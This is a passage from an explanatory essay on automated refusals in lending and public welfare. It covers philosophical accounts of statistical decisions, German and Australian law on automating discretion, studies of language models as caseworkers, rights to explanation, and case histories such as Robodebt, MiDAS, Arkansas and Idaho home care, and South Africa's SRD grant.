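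Creel and Hellman recommend adding randomness to lending decisions. Several models can be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. Suppose one wrongly refuses Alice but approves Juan, and another does the reverse. If all lenders use the first model, Alice never gets a loan. If each lender picks one of the two at random for each application, she has an even chance of approval each time, and the chance that ten lenders all refuse her is about 1 in 1,000. This costs the lenders almost nothing, but it doesn't help a borrower whom both models wrongly refuse.

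Choosing a model at random is a poor remedy for a public agency, which already has the power that worries Creel and Hellman. Mrs Pardoe has no second agency to try, so her care would depend on a single draw. A different method, such as another visit by someone who hasn't seen the first result, would help her more.

### Two clients with the same score

Two invented applicants, Owen Hale and Maria Lund, ask the same lender for a loan to cover the deposit on a flat. The model gives each a 35% risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 30%. Mr Hale has a steady job but missed five of his last twelve loan payments. Ms Lund has paid her own bills on time for nine years. Her score reflects her postcode and the debts her former husband ran up on their joint account after he left. She has a letter from the bank confirming how the debts arose. The positions would require roughly the following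 for these two applications.

| Position | Mr Hale | Ms Lund |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the person only, read strictly | No refusal on the score, or on any other prediction drawn from other borrowers | The same |
| A causal link (Thomson) | His missed payments can count, since whatever caused them may cause a default. They guarantee nothing. | The lender needs evidence connected with how she herself handles debt. |
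| Sensitivity (Enoch and colleagues) | The score can count to the extent that it would have been lower had he been a safer borrower. | The score would be much the same however safe she was, so the lender should look further. |
| Generalization is unavoidable (Schauer, 2003) | Refusal is acceptable if the score predicts better than the practical alternatives. | The same |
| All reasonably available information (Lippert-Rasmussen) | The lender should ask why he missed the payments, then decide. | The lender should read the letter, then decide. |
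| Respect for choices (Eidelson) | His missed payments count, but so does any sign that he has changed. | Her nine years of payments should count for more than her postcode. |
| Human judgement (Binns) | A person considers his case on its merits. | A person considers her case on its merits. |
| Reasonable endorsement (Rubel and colleagues) | He could endorse a system that counts his own record, if it is reliable enough for the stakes. | She could not endorse one that holds her responsible for her former husband's debts. |
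| Repeated exclusion (Creel and Hellman) | One lender may refuse him. If all lenders use the score, shutting him out needs a strong justification. | One lender may refuse her, however foolishly. If all lenders do, they wrong her. |

Most of these positions require, or at least allow, the lender to read Ms Lund's letter. They differ on whether the lender may refuse her if there is no letter and it can't easily find out who ran up the debts. Lippert-Rasmussen's account would then permit the refusal, because the lender has used all the information reasonably available, and so would Schauer's if the score predicts well. Thomson's requirement of a causal link would still count against it, as would Eidelson's concern for Ms Lund's own choices. For Creel and Hellman, it would depend on whether she could get the money elsewhere.

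## Rules, discretion and what more capable models change

Checking Ms Lund's age means applying a fixed rule, judging whether the bank's letter excuses her debts means applying an open standard, and assessing whether she will repay means predicting an event. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. People who disagree about automated refusals often have different tasks in mind.

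### What counts as an error

A fixed rule bases a decision on specified facts. If a pension starts at 65, an official or a program needs only the applicant's date of birth. An error is either a wrong fact or a misapplied rule, and anyone with the right documents can prove it, but correction can be slow. Universal Credit adjusts payments automatically to the earnings that employers report. *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare* (Well, Currie and Stewart, 2023) notes that a claimant whose payslip contradicts the employer's figure has to wait weeks for the right amount.

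An open standard leaves more for officials to decide. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which serves Australians with permanent and significant disabilities, pays for supports that are "reasonable and necessary". According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must consider value for money, whether the support works, what family and other informal carers do, and whether another service should pay. These considerations have no fixed weights. Suppose the parents of a disabled ten-year-old ask for a paid carer every Saturday. One experienced official might agree because the parents are exhausted, while another might refuse because a local day programme offers better value. They could disagree in this way even if both knew all the facts and neither had made an error.

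An official makes an error if she ignores a relevant consideration, relies on an irrelevant one such as the family's religion, or reaches a result that no reasonable official could reach. Deciding two matching cases differently is also a fault, even if each decision would have been acceptable alone.

This affects how to test a model. If two good officials agree on 80 of 100 such cases, a model that agrees with the first official on 80 has done as well as the second, and its 20 disagreements can't all count as mistakes. Agreement on all 100 would show only that the model had copied the first official, including her bad habits.

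A single outcome can't refute a forecast. If Mr Hale repays his loan, the model's 35% risk of default may still have been right, and only poor calibration across many borrowers would show an error.

Some tasks look like applying a rule but contain a judgement. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman might have earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Her average would have been A$500 a fortnight, so her honest reports of no income would have looked false. The division was correct, but using the result as evidence assumed that her pay had been steady. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the scheme affected half a million people, and addressing the injustice cost taxpayers about $2 billion.

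Michigan's MiDAS system contained a hidden judgement about intent. As Well and colleagues describe it, the system sent suspected claimants a letter asking whether they had intentionally submitted false information, with no space for an open-ended explanation. If claimants didn't answer within ten days, it could cut off their benefits, take money from their wages and seize their tax refunds. A missed deadline is easy for a computer to detect but is poor evidence that someone lied.

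### From the front desk to the software

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other front-line staff in effect make public policy. What people get depends on thousands of decisions by staff who have too many clients, too little time and conflicting goals, even though a legislature may have promised help to everyone in need. Discretion lets these workers respond to situations the rule-makers didn't foresee, but it also lets them ration help. Lipsky described how overloaded staff favour clients who are likely to succeed, fall back on stereotypes and make it tiresome to ask for help.

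Critics of automation tend to use the first half of this account. In *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the policy researcher Laura Davy cites Lipsky to criticise the Australian aged-care tool. She argues that an assessment without discretion can respond only to what the tool allows. But the discretion that lets a nurse add hours for Mrs Pardoe also lets her add them only for clients she likes.

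In 2002, the scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used Dutch student grants and traffic fines to describe how computers change who exercises discretion. In a *street-level* bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and decide their cases. In a *screen-level* one, they enter details into a computer that guides the decision. In a *system-level* one, the software decides, and the remaining staff mostly build the system or handle questions and complaints. Discretion then lies with the legal and technical staff who turn the law into software, and they exercise it once for everybody, usually before any client has applied.

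Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, imagine a benefit for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Checking citizenship against a register means applying a rule, but judging the risk of poverty requires discretion. A designer could make the second condition computable by replacing it with an income limit of, say, A$500 a week. The designer might regard the limit as a technical detail, but it determines who gets the benefit. It would exclude a woman with an income of A$600 a week and A$300 in medical bills, even though no official had considered her case.

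Designers and managers also choose how much front-line staff will understand of a model's results. Well and colleagues cite a New York City project to predict repeat reports of child abuse, whose staff chose a model for its accuracy over one whose results were easier to explain.

Automation doesn't always take discretion away from front-line staff. The same study examined whether Germany had automated welfare in the way critics had described in the United States and Britain. It looked at ALLEGRO, the software behind Arbeitslosengeld II, which was Germany's means-tested benefit for unemployed people until it was replaced in 2023. ALLEGRO partly automated eligibility assessments, but it left staff broad discretion and did not use historical data to score claimants' risk. It did increase surveillance by sharing claimants' data with outside agencies.

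Software and discretion could coexist partly because of how the benefit worked. The amount depended on income and household, so a computer could calculate it. Claimants also had duties, such as looking for work, but German law excused those who had an important reason for not meeting them. An official could use judgment to decide whether a sick child was reason enough, without changing the calculation.

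### Germany's test

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither *discretion* nor a *margin of assessment*. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, and statutes usually signal it with the word "may". A margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether a loosely defined condition is met, as when examiners grade an essay. Courts check such assessments only for certain kinds of mistake.

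The test is clear, but it leaves some difficult judgements open to full automation. German courts decide the meaning of most open terms for themselves, on the principle that the law has one right answer. Such a term gives the authority no margin of assessment, so section 35a doesn't stop a machine from applying it, even when sensible people disagree about it. The test can also prevent full automation of a harmless decision, if the statute uses the word "may" for something trivial, such as waiving a five-euro fee.

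Section 35a does not govern ALLEGRO, because social benefits have their own procedural law. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also requires the authority to consider significant facts from the client that the automatic procedure would miss. That requirement would help Mrs Pardoe more than a ban on automated discretion would. If her daughter wrote to the agency on her behalf about the untouched pills, the agency would have to take them into account, even if a points table left it no discretion.

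### Australia's test

Australia took a different approach when it reformed the NDIS. Parliament passed the amending law on 19 August 2026, according to the scheme's official website (NDIS, 2026), and the Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force. The government's summary of the Senate's final amendments mentions none on automation, so the law probably works as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes.

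According to the memorandum, the agency's chief executive may arrange for computers to make an *evaluative determination*, which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is valid. The chief executive must first write a standard operating procedure in the form of a decision tree. It lists circumstances in which the answer must always be yes and others in which it must always be no. These circumstances must be objective enough for a program to establish. Every other case goes to a person.

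The law allows automation under four sections, one on the contents of participants' existing plans and three on payments and prices. The minister can add other sections by an instrument that Parliament may veto.

The government's case is strongest for payments. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, and spending five minutes checking each one by hand would take over 7,000 full-time staff. Many of the checks are close to fixed rules, such as whether a claim is late or would exceed the funding in a plan. They count as evaluative partly because the Act requires the chief executive to be "satisfied" on these points. The broad definition removes a legal doubt about ordinary payment software and also opens the way to more ambitious uses.

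The law also includes several safeguards. A notice about an automated decision must state that a computer made it. The chief executive can replace an incorrect decision, with effect from the original date. After amendments in July, the chief executive must publish each procedure at least seven days before making it, and an independent reviewer will examine the changes in 2029, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). But if the chief executive fails to take reasonable steps to keep the automation lawful, that failure alone would not make any decision invalid.

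Edward Santow, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021, opposed the automation provisions while the bill was before Parliament. Brennan and colleagues said in their submission that they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let computers make discretionary decisions. They argued that such decisions need someone who can consider an individual's circumstances and depart from the computer's answer. They thought Parliament should generally forbid automating discretion, except where it clearly benefits the person affected. They also objected that the standard operating procedure is the chief executive's own document, which Parliament can't veto.

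The requirement for a decision tree partly answers them. If it works as the memorandum describes, no computer will weigh a mother's exhaustion against the cost of a carer, because the agency will have decided in advance that certain plain facts settle the matter. This is the shift that Bovens and Zouridis described, with the chief executive doing much of the designing. The approach depends on whether those facts "always" settle the matter. Few people would object to a procedure that approved any item that costs less than A$100, is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. But to refuse everyone in a listed situation, the agency must be sure that no other fact could change the answer, which is much harder to know when the standard is open.

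Critics worry more about plans than payments. In a report later tabled in the Senate, Guardian Australia described an internal briefing that said a computer program would generate NDIS plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them. The 2026 law doesn't list the sections on this new kind of planning, which starts in April 2027. The memorandum says computers will at least assist with the planning, but leaves open whether the minister will add those sections. Parliament has therefore allowed automated discretion without yet knowing how far it will extend to decisions about what a person needs.

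### Judgements that no machine should make

Brennan and colleagues write that AI systems can rarely assess individual circumstances with nuance, "no matter how sophisticated the system". This is a claim about capability, and better systems could prove it wrong. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an objection that does not depend on capability. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can, including making the decisions of judges and psychiatrists. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

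The book gives two arguments for this conclusion. The first is that nobody knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should give them tasks that need wisdom. This argument would no longer hold if somebody found out how. The second is that even if a computer reached the correct decision, it would do so on a basis no human being should accept, because it has no share in human life. It has never been ill, poor or afraid of losing its home. More accurate decisions would not answer this objection.

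The obvious reply is that clients have more to lose from a wrong decision than from one made without a human. Suppose a panel of experienced officials, with plenty of time, reviews the cases of 800 people who should have received help and finds that the caseworkers refused 80 of them and a model refused 20. An agency that keeps the caseworkers because it believes humans should decide leaves 60 more people without help. If Lipsky is right about how overloaded staff cope, the caseworkers may not be showing much wisdom either.

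Weizenbaum's second argument seems strong for some judgements and weak for others that fall under the same legal standard. The Senate's amendments to the NDIS law spell out the care that any parent should provide, including supervision and emotional support, and exclude from it the extra care a child needs because of a disability. Separating the two can mean telling an exhausted mother that she must do more. That is a moral demand, and she might reasonably want it to come from someone who knows what tiredness is. The "reasonable and necessary" standard also covers whether a shower chair fits her bathroom, and it is hard to see why a human should have to judge that.

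### Language models as caseworkers

Until recently this dispute was mostly hypothetical, because no program could read a case file and weigh its contents. Language models can at least produce an assessment that looks like the result of such weighing. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested whether these models could stand in for the staff who decide which homeless people get help first. The researchers ran ready-made models on real records of people seeking services, using local machines to keep the records confidential. They then compared the models' priorities with the vulnerability scores that communities had adopted and with the help people had received.

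The models' priorities were highly inconsistent. They changed between runs on the same records, differed from one model to another and departed from the vulnerability scores. The models also predicted the real allocations poorly, which the researchers took as a sign that the models lacked the staff's unwritten expertise. When the models only had to choose between two people, however, their choices broadly resembled those of members of the public.

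A model can do fairly well at comparing people two at a time and still fail to produce a usable list. It might put Ann ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carl and Carl ahead of Ann, and no ranking fits all three choices. Agreeing with the public does little to recommend a model if the public knows little about homelessness. A model that disagrees with past allocations is not always wrong, since staff may have placed people according to which rooms were free.

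Inconsistency between runs is serious but fairly easy to repair. If a model puts Ann ahead of Ben for a place in 60% of runs, an agency that runs it 101 times and takes the majority would give Ann the place about 98% of the time. But if Ben needs the place more, taking the majority raises the agency's error rate from 60% to about 98%.

A Canadian study, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), used language models for a more modest task. The researchers worked with a large child-welfare agency that suspected it was staying involved with some families for too long. Each family has a service plan with goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger, and caseworkers record what happens in long notes. The researchers used one program to find common topics in the plans and notes. They then used Llama 3.1, a language model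 they could run without sending data outside, to identify which notes were relevant to the goals, and compared its answers with their own labels.

The tools could help show whether a case was progressing or had gone off course, but they missed developments that only someone with social-work training would recognise, which was where the practitioners most wanted help. A note might record that a father attended all eight sessions of a course, and a model can easily match that to a goal. It is harder to tell from the file whether his children are still afraid of him, and the answer may be in something the caseworker chose not to write down.

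Neither study shows what the strongest current models can do. The Canadian study used a model from 2024, and the homelessness study tested models available in 2025 without adapting them to the work. Newer models would probably make fewer reading errors and vary less. The studies are still evidence that an agency can't infer a model's fitness for this work from its general fluency.

American states are nevertheless buying such systems in a hurry. The radio programme Marketplace, drawing on Rebecca Plevin's reporting for Proof News, says states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications for SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, and catch possible mistakes before benefits go out. States now face financial penalties under a 2025 law, which set them at 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits for states with payment error rates of 6% or more.

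Much of this checking applies fixed rules to untidy documents, which is a sensible use of a language model. If a payslip shows $410 a week and the caseworker typed $140, a model that detects the mismatch will prevent an overpayment. It could also catch an underpayment, which counts towards the error rate too. Wrongful denials don't count, because the federal government measures them separately. When the system flags an unclear document, a state can therefore protect its rate by refusing the application, even if the family qualifies. A better model would raise fewer false flags, but the state would still gain by refusing doubtful applications.

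### What greater capability leaves open

Of the complaints about computers, the one better models are most likely to overcome is that they force people into fixed categories. A language model can connect the nurse's comment about the burnt pans with the untouched pills and ask what Mrs Pardoe ate yesterday, so weighing an unforeseen fact no longer always requires a person. But even a more capable model would know about the pans only if somebody had seen them and recorded it.

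Forecasts will improve less, because much of what decides whether a client defaults or loses her home hasn't happened yet. Open standards are difficult for a different reason, which is that reasonable people weigh the same factors differently. A very capable model might consider every factor in the NDIS law, treat similar families alike and write a better argument than most officials, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give the parents' exhaustion and the cost of the carer. Homelessness scores involve the same kind of judgment, because they reflect what local communities think matters most. A model could follow those priorities if somebody stated them clearly, but greater capability would not entitle it to replace them.

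An agency could find out which kind of objection it faces. It could have its caseworkers and a model decide the same 200 files, then ask experienced staff and former clients to judge the decisions without knowing whether a caseworker or the model had made them. If the judges preferred the caseworkers' decisions, the model would not be good enough yet. If they preferred the model's and people still objected to using it, the objection would be about who should have the authority to decide, and testing the model's accuracy again could not settle it.

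Better models will also make it less clear what the Australian test allows to be automated. Whether a claim is late is objective enough for a program to ascertain, but whether a parent is exhausted isn't, at least with older software. A language model could read a doctor's letter and give a yes or no answer about exhaustion, perhaps as consistently as it reads a date. If "objective" comes to mean that a program can answer reliably, each new model will open more judgements to automation without any change in the law. Better models don't affect the German test in this way, because section 35a rules out full automation wherever a statute gives officials discretion, until the legislature changes the law.

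## Reasons, appeal and responsibility for a refusal

A client who gets less than she asked for will usually want to know why, even if the law let a machine decide. Suppose Mrs Pardoe asks why she got four hours of help a week rather than nine. A good answer would let her correct a mistake, such as an entry that she can shower alone. It would also help her decide what to do next, such as having her daughter present at the next assessment or paying for a carer herself. And it would tell her who is responsible for the points table, so that somebody has to defend it or change it.

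### What a refused client needs to know

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives these uses a common basis in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to those who decide about them and to pursue those interests within an institution's rules. Before a decision, they need to know the rules well enough to act on them. Afterwards, they need to know how an official or a program applied the rules, so they can find errors and hold someone to account. The interest is strongest where an institution has power over people who can't easily leave it, so it is stronger with a benefits agency than with one of twenty phone companies.

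Vredenburgh wants people to learn both which rules produced a decision and what justifies those rules. Mrs Pardoe might learn that she scored 21 points, that level 5 starts at 30 and that the shower question is worth nine. She would still need to know why the table gives so few points for a failing memory, because she can lose five hours to a bad rule even when the agency applies it correctly.

Auditors can find errors without explaining anything to clients, as a defender of opaque models could point out, and they are certainly better than individual clients at finding patterns across thousands of cases. But an auditor with only the agency's file would see that Mrs Pardoe reported showering alone and that the table gave her the right points for that answer. Her daughter knows the answer is false, but she will think of correcting it only if somebody tells her it mattered.

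Explanations cost money and can help people cheat, so the right to them can't be unlimited. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, defend only a *defeasible* claim to information, one that a strong enough reason can outweigh. They base it on *practical agency*, the ability to act effectively on one's values, and *cognitive agency*, the ability to govern one's own beliefs and attitudes by assessing the facts. Cognitive agency gives people a claim to reasons even when they can do nothing about a refusal. For example, a teacher who loses her job can't tell whether to feel ashamed or angry until she knows whether the school judged her work fairly.

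Whether a person can contest a faulty background check can depend on knowing what it reported. Catherine Taylor knew that she had to disprove a drug charge, but Carmen Arroyo knew only that the check on her son had found a disqualifying record, so she had nothing specific to contest.

Taylor's case also shows that knowing about an error may not be enough to correct it. One company that held false information about her had a policy of never changing its records when someone reported an error. Rubel and colleagues add that employers and landlords rarely reverse a decision after learning that the report behind it was wrong, since by then somebody else has the job or the flat. Reasons therefore help most when the client receives them before the refusal takes effect and somebody has a duty to act on the client's reply.

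### From the welfare hearing to the computer program

The US Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City used to stop a family's payments after a short written notice and hold a full hearing only later. The Court ruled that the Constitution required the hearing to come first. The city had to tell recipients why it meant to stop their payments, let them present evidence and question hostile witnesses in person, and have an impartial official decide based on that evidence and state the reasons. The Court reasoned that someone who loses the money she lives on has to spend her days finding food, which leaves her less able to fight the decision.

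The ruling protected people who already received benefits, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same right. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding an oral hearing. Judges now weigh the client's interest and the risk of error, including how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, against the cost to the government. This test resembles the earlier comparison of wrongful refusals with the cost of referral, although judges don't put numbers on the three factors.

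A hearing works well when the error is specific to one family's case. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the error is often in the software's rules instead. Programmers who translate a statute into code can change the law by mistake, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. A hearing officer could correct one of these decisions and still leave the incorrect rule in place for the next family.

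Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the rules they apply in each case, and that hearing officers explain in detail how much they rely on a computer's result. She also argued that the *Mathews* comparison undervalues such measures, because an agency repairs a program once and everybody benefits. For example, if a faulty rule takes $300 a month from each of 10,000 families, they lose $3 million a month, six times the cost of a $500,000 audit trail. The same expense would seem absurd if the rule affected only one family.

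### What a credit agency has to explain

The most important recent ruling in Europe concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts, an Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman known in court as CK because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet gave her too little.

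In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a concise and intelligible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A complicated formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

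Companies often cite trade secrets when they refuse to explain a credit score. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company must now take such a claim to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides, rather than decide it alone. The EU's top court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access where it would reveal a business secret.

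The right covers only decisions that the GDPR treats as solely automated, and it entitles the client to information, not to the contract. In CK's case, the phone operator had refused her but the credit agency knew how the score worked, so she had to pursue a company she had never asked for anything. The court in Vienna referred its questions in February 2022 and waited three years for the answers. Few people would pursue a €10 contract for that long, although the ruling will help others who seek the same information.

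### Three ways to explain one refusal

A lender can explain to a client how the model works, name the main factors in her case, or offer a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have changed the result. All three can be true, but some can be much more useful than others. One example is Maria Lund, the borrower whose former husband ran up debts on their joint account. The lender estimates her risk of default at 35% and refuses anyone above 30%.

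Suppose its model works by simple addition. Everyone starts at 25%. Ms Lund's joint-account debts add 14 percentage points and her postcode adds 6. Her nine years of paid bills take off 4. Income takes off 2.5 points for every £1,000 above £20,000, and she earns £22,400, which takes off another 6:

25 + 14 + 6 − 4 − 6 = 35

| Explanation | What the lender tells her | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
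| How the model works | The starting figure, the points for each item and the 30% limit | Check the sum if she also gets her own entries, or object to the use of postcodes |
| Main factors in her case | "Debts on your joint account added 14 points and your postcode added 6." | Send the bank's letter showing who ran up the debts |
| Counterfactual | "With income £2,000 higher you would have qualified." | Earn more, if she can |

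The counterfactual is correct. With £2,000 more, her income would take 11 points off her risk instead of 6, and her risk would be exactly 30%. But Ms Lund can't raise her own pay, and the sentence leads her to look for a raise when she already has a letter that might get her the loan. Without the joint debts, her risk would be 21%, which she couldn't learn from a statement about her income.

Following the advice might not work either. If she moves to a job that pays £2,000 more, the model could add 3 points because she has been there less than a year, which would put her at 33%. The lender might also lower its limit to 28% before she applies again. The statement covers only the case where her income rises and nothing else changes, which is rare.

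Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method searches for the smallest change in a person's data that would have produced the result she wanted. It works even for a neural network that nobody can describe in plain words, and the company doesn't have to reveal its formula. They suggested giving people several counterfactuals, since some might be more useful than others.

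It is hard to decide which change is the smallest. A computer can't compare £2,000 of income with a joint debt until somebody chooses a scale for both. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out that the company usually makes such choices, although it doesn't know what each client finds easy or hard to change. A company that would rather not argue about Ms Lund's divorce can choose the sentence about income without lying.

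Counterfactuals are much better at exposing wrong facts. If the agency told Mrs Pardoe that she would have got level 5 if she had been unable to shower alone, her daughter would see at once that the record was wrong, because Mrs Pardoe already can't shower alone. But if the agency said that she would have qualified with two more hospital stays, she would have no mistake to correct and nothing she should try to bring about.

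In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for a refusal. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. This rule suits a model that adds up points. In a more complicated model, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so the "main" factor may change with the method of calculating it or with the borrower used for comparison. French law requires more of public bodies, which must disclose on request the data they processed, its source and the weights they applied to the person's situation. For a points table like Mrs Pardoe's, that would be close to a complete explanation.

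### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The state then gave the decision to an algorithm that used about 60 facts from an assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers. In *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), the journalist Colin Lecher described the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved.

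Clients who objected had to show that they needed more hours, but the nurses who assessed them couldn't explain how the answers had led to the tier. The explanation came out only when Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. Its lawyers found that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, which gave wrong results for hundreds of people. A client couldn't have found this error by comparing her hours with her needs, and neither could a hearing officer who took the tier as given.

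In May 2018, more than two years after the change, a state judge struck the method down because Arkansas hadn't given the public proper notice before adopting it. He didn't have to decide whether the tiers matched people's needs. The ruling fits Citron's argument because the state erred in how it made a general rule, and individual hearings wouldn't have corrected that error.

Idaho made a similar change in 2011 for adults with developmental disabilities. A formula set each person's Medicaid budget, and some budgets fell by as much as 30%. When families asked how it worked, the state claimed the formula was a trade secret. Clients had to contest cuts without knowing what had caused them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued on behalf of about 4,000 people, and a court ordered the state to disclose the formula.

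In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017), the ACLU's Jay Stanley reported that officials had discarded about two thirds of their historical records because of errors and then built the formula on the rest. A federal judge ruled in March 2016 that the state had violated due process, nearly five years after the cuts began. An earlier injunction had halted reductions for many clients, which probably helped them more than the final judgment did. Such interim protection serves the purpose of *Goldberg*, because clients keep their care while the case is decided.

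### Fraud and debt in Michigan and Australia

In Arkansas and Idaho, clients had to show that they needed more than the program gave them. Michigan's MiDAS system made unemployment claimants disprove an accusation. From October 2013, it compared their records with employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Some mismatches arose because it spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks she hadn't worked. It often sent its questions to an online account that the claimant had stopped checking when her benefits ended, so she could miss the ten-day deadline to respond without knowing she had been accused.

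The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 owed $10,000 in repayment and penalty, before interest. The agency would normally have to prove intent to establish fraud, but when a claimant missed the deadline, it often didn't have to prove anything.

Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and spent until 2017 reviewing old cases and refunding money, but a refund couldn't undo a bankruptcy that had happened in the meantime. The state's Supreme Court allowed the victims' claim for damages in 2022, and a judge approved the $20 million settlement in 2024, more than ten years after the first findings.

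Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts from averaged income and left people to disprove them. Someone who had worked for a few months in 2011 might have to find payslips from an employer that had since closed, while the government relied on a calculation that couldn't show what she had earned in any fortnight. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the class-action settlement in 2021, found that debts had been wrongly asserted against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (Recanati, 2024) gives 381,000 as the total number of people wrongly flagged, but that figure leaves out those who never paid.

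Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge the ruling in a higher court, where a loss would have been public and hard to ignore. Since the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, other recipients couldn't learn that the argument had worked. According to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), this kind of review failed because the government had "gamed it", and the tribunal corrected only an estimated 0.05% of the errors.

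In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's ruling, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A recipient named Deanna Amato had taken her case to the Federal Court. An early, correct ruling on appeal can still leave nearly everyone without a remedy if the agency has no duty to apply it to people who didn't appeal.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who couldn't support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month, and people qualify only if their monthly income is R624 or less. The social security agency, SASSA, checks this by computer, using government databases and applicants' bank accounts.

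The bank check counts every deposit as income. Suppose a woman with no earnings receives R700 from her sister to buy medicine for their mother. The deposit is above R624, so she loses the month's grant. If she appeals, she has to show that the money wasn't income. But the regulations forbid her to submit evidence that she didn't provide when she applied, and the online form had no place for her sister's message or the pharmacy receipt.

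The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judge Twala (2025) ruled that the automated checks, the online-only application and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people could stay on a tax or student-aid register long after they had left work or college. The government wanted applicants to keep these records up to date. Twala called that absurd, because the databases belong to the government.

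Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when stricter rules took effect in April 2022. The rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the fall can't be used to measure the errors of the automated checks. A research unit estimated in 2021 that the system wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. That estimate relied on officials' statements about how old their unemployment data was, and it predates the 2022 rules, which made the bank check decisive. The campaigners cited the estimate in their submissions, but Twala didn't adopt it as a finding.

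The Treasury has a serious counterargument, which is that the state needs some automated way to stop fraud when it receives millions of applications. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary. The Treasury also argued that a broader appeal could correct the mistakes, and the government conceded in court that the existing appeal was too narrow. Twala replied that even a better appeal would leave people waiting. A correct decision after three months is of limited use to somebody who needs R370 for food.

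The government asked for about two years to plan improvements to the grant, but the High Court judge gave it four months. The government appealed instead. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges also asked whether people too poor to own a phone should have to apply online. They reserved judgment. The Department of Social Development can't finalise its policy on basic income support until they rule, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. More than three years after the case began, the High Court's orders had not taken effect, and about eight million people were receiving the grant under rules the judge had found unconstitutional.

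### What appeals reveal

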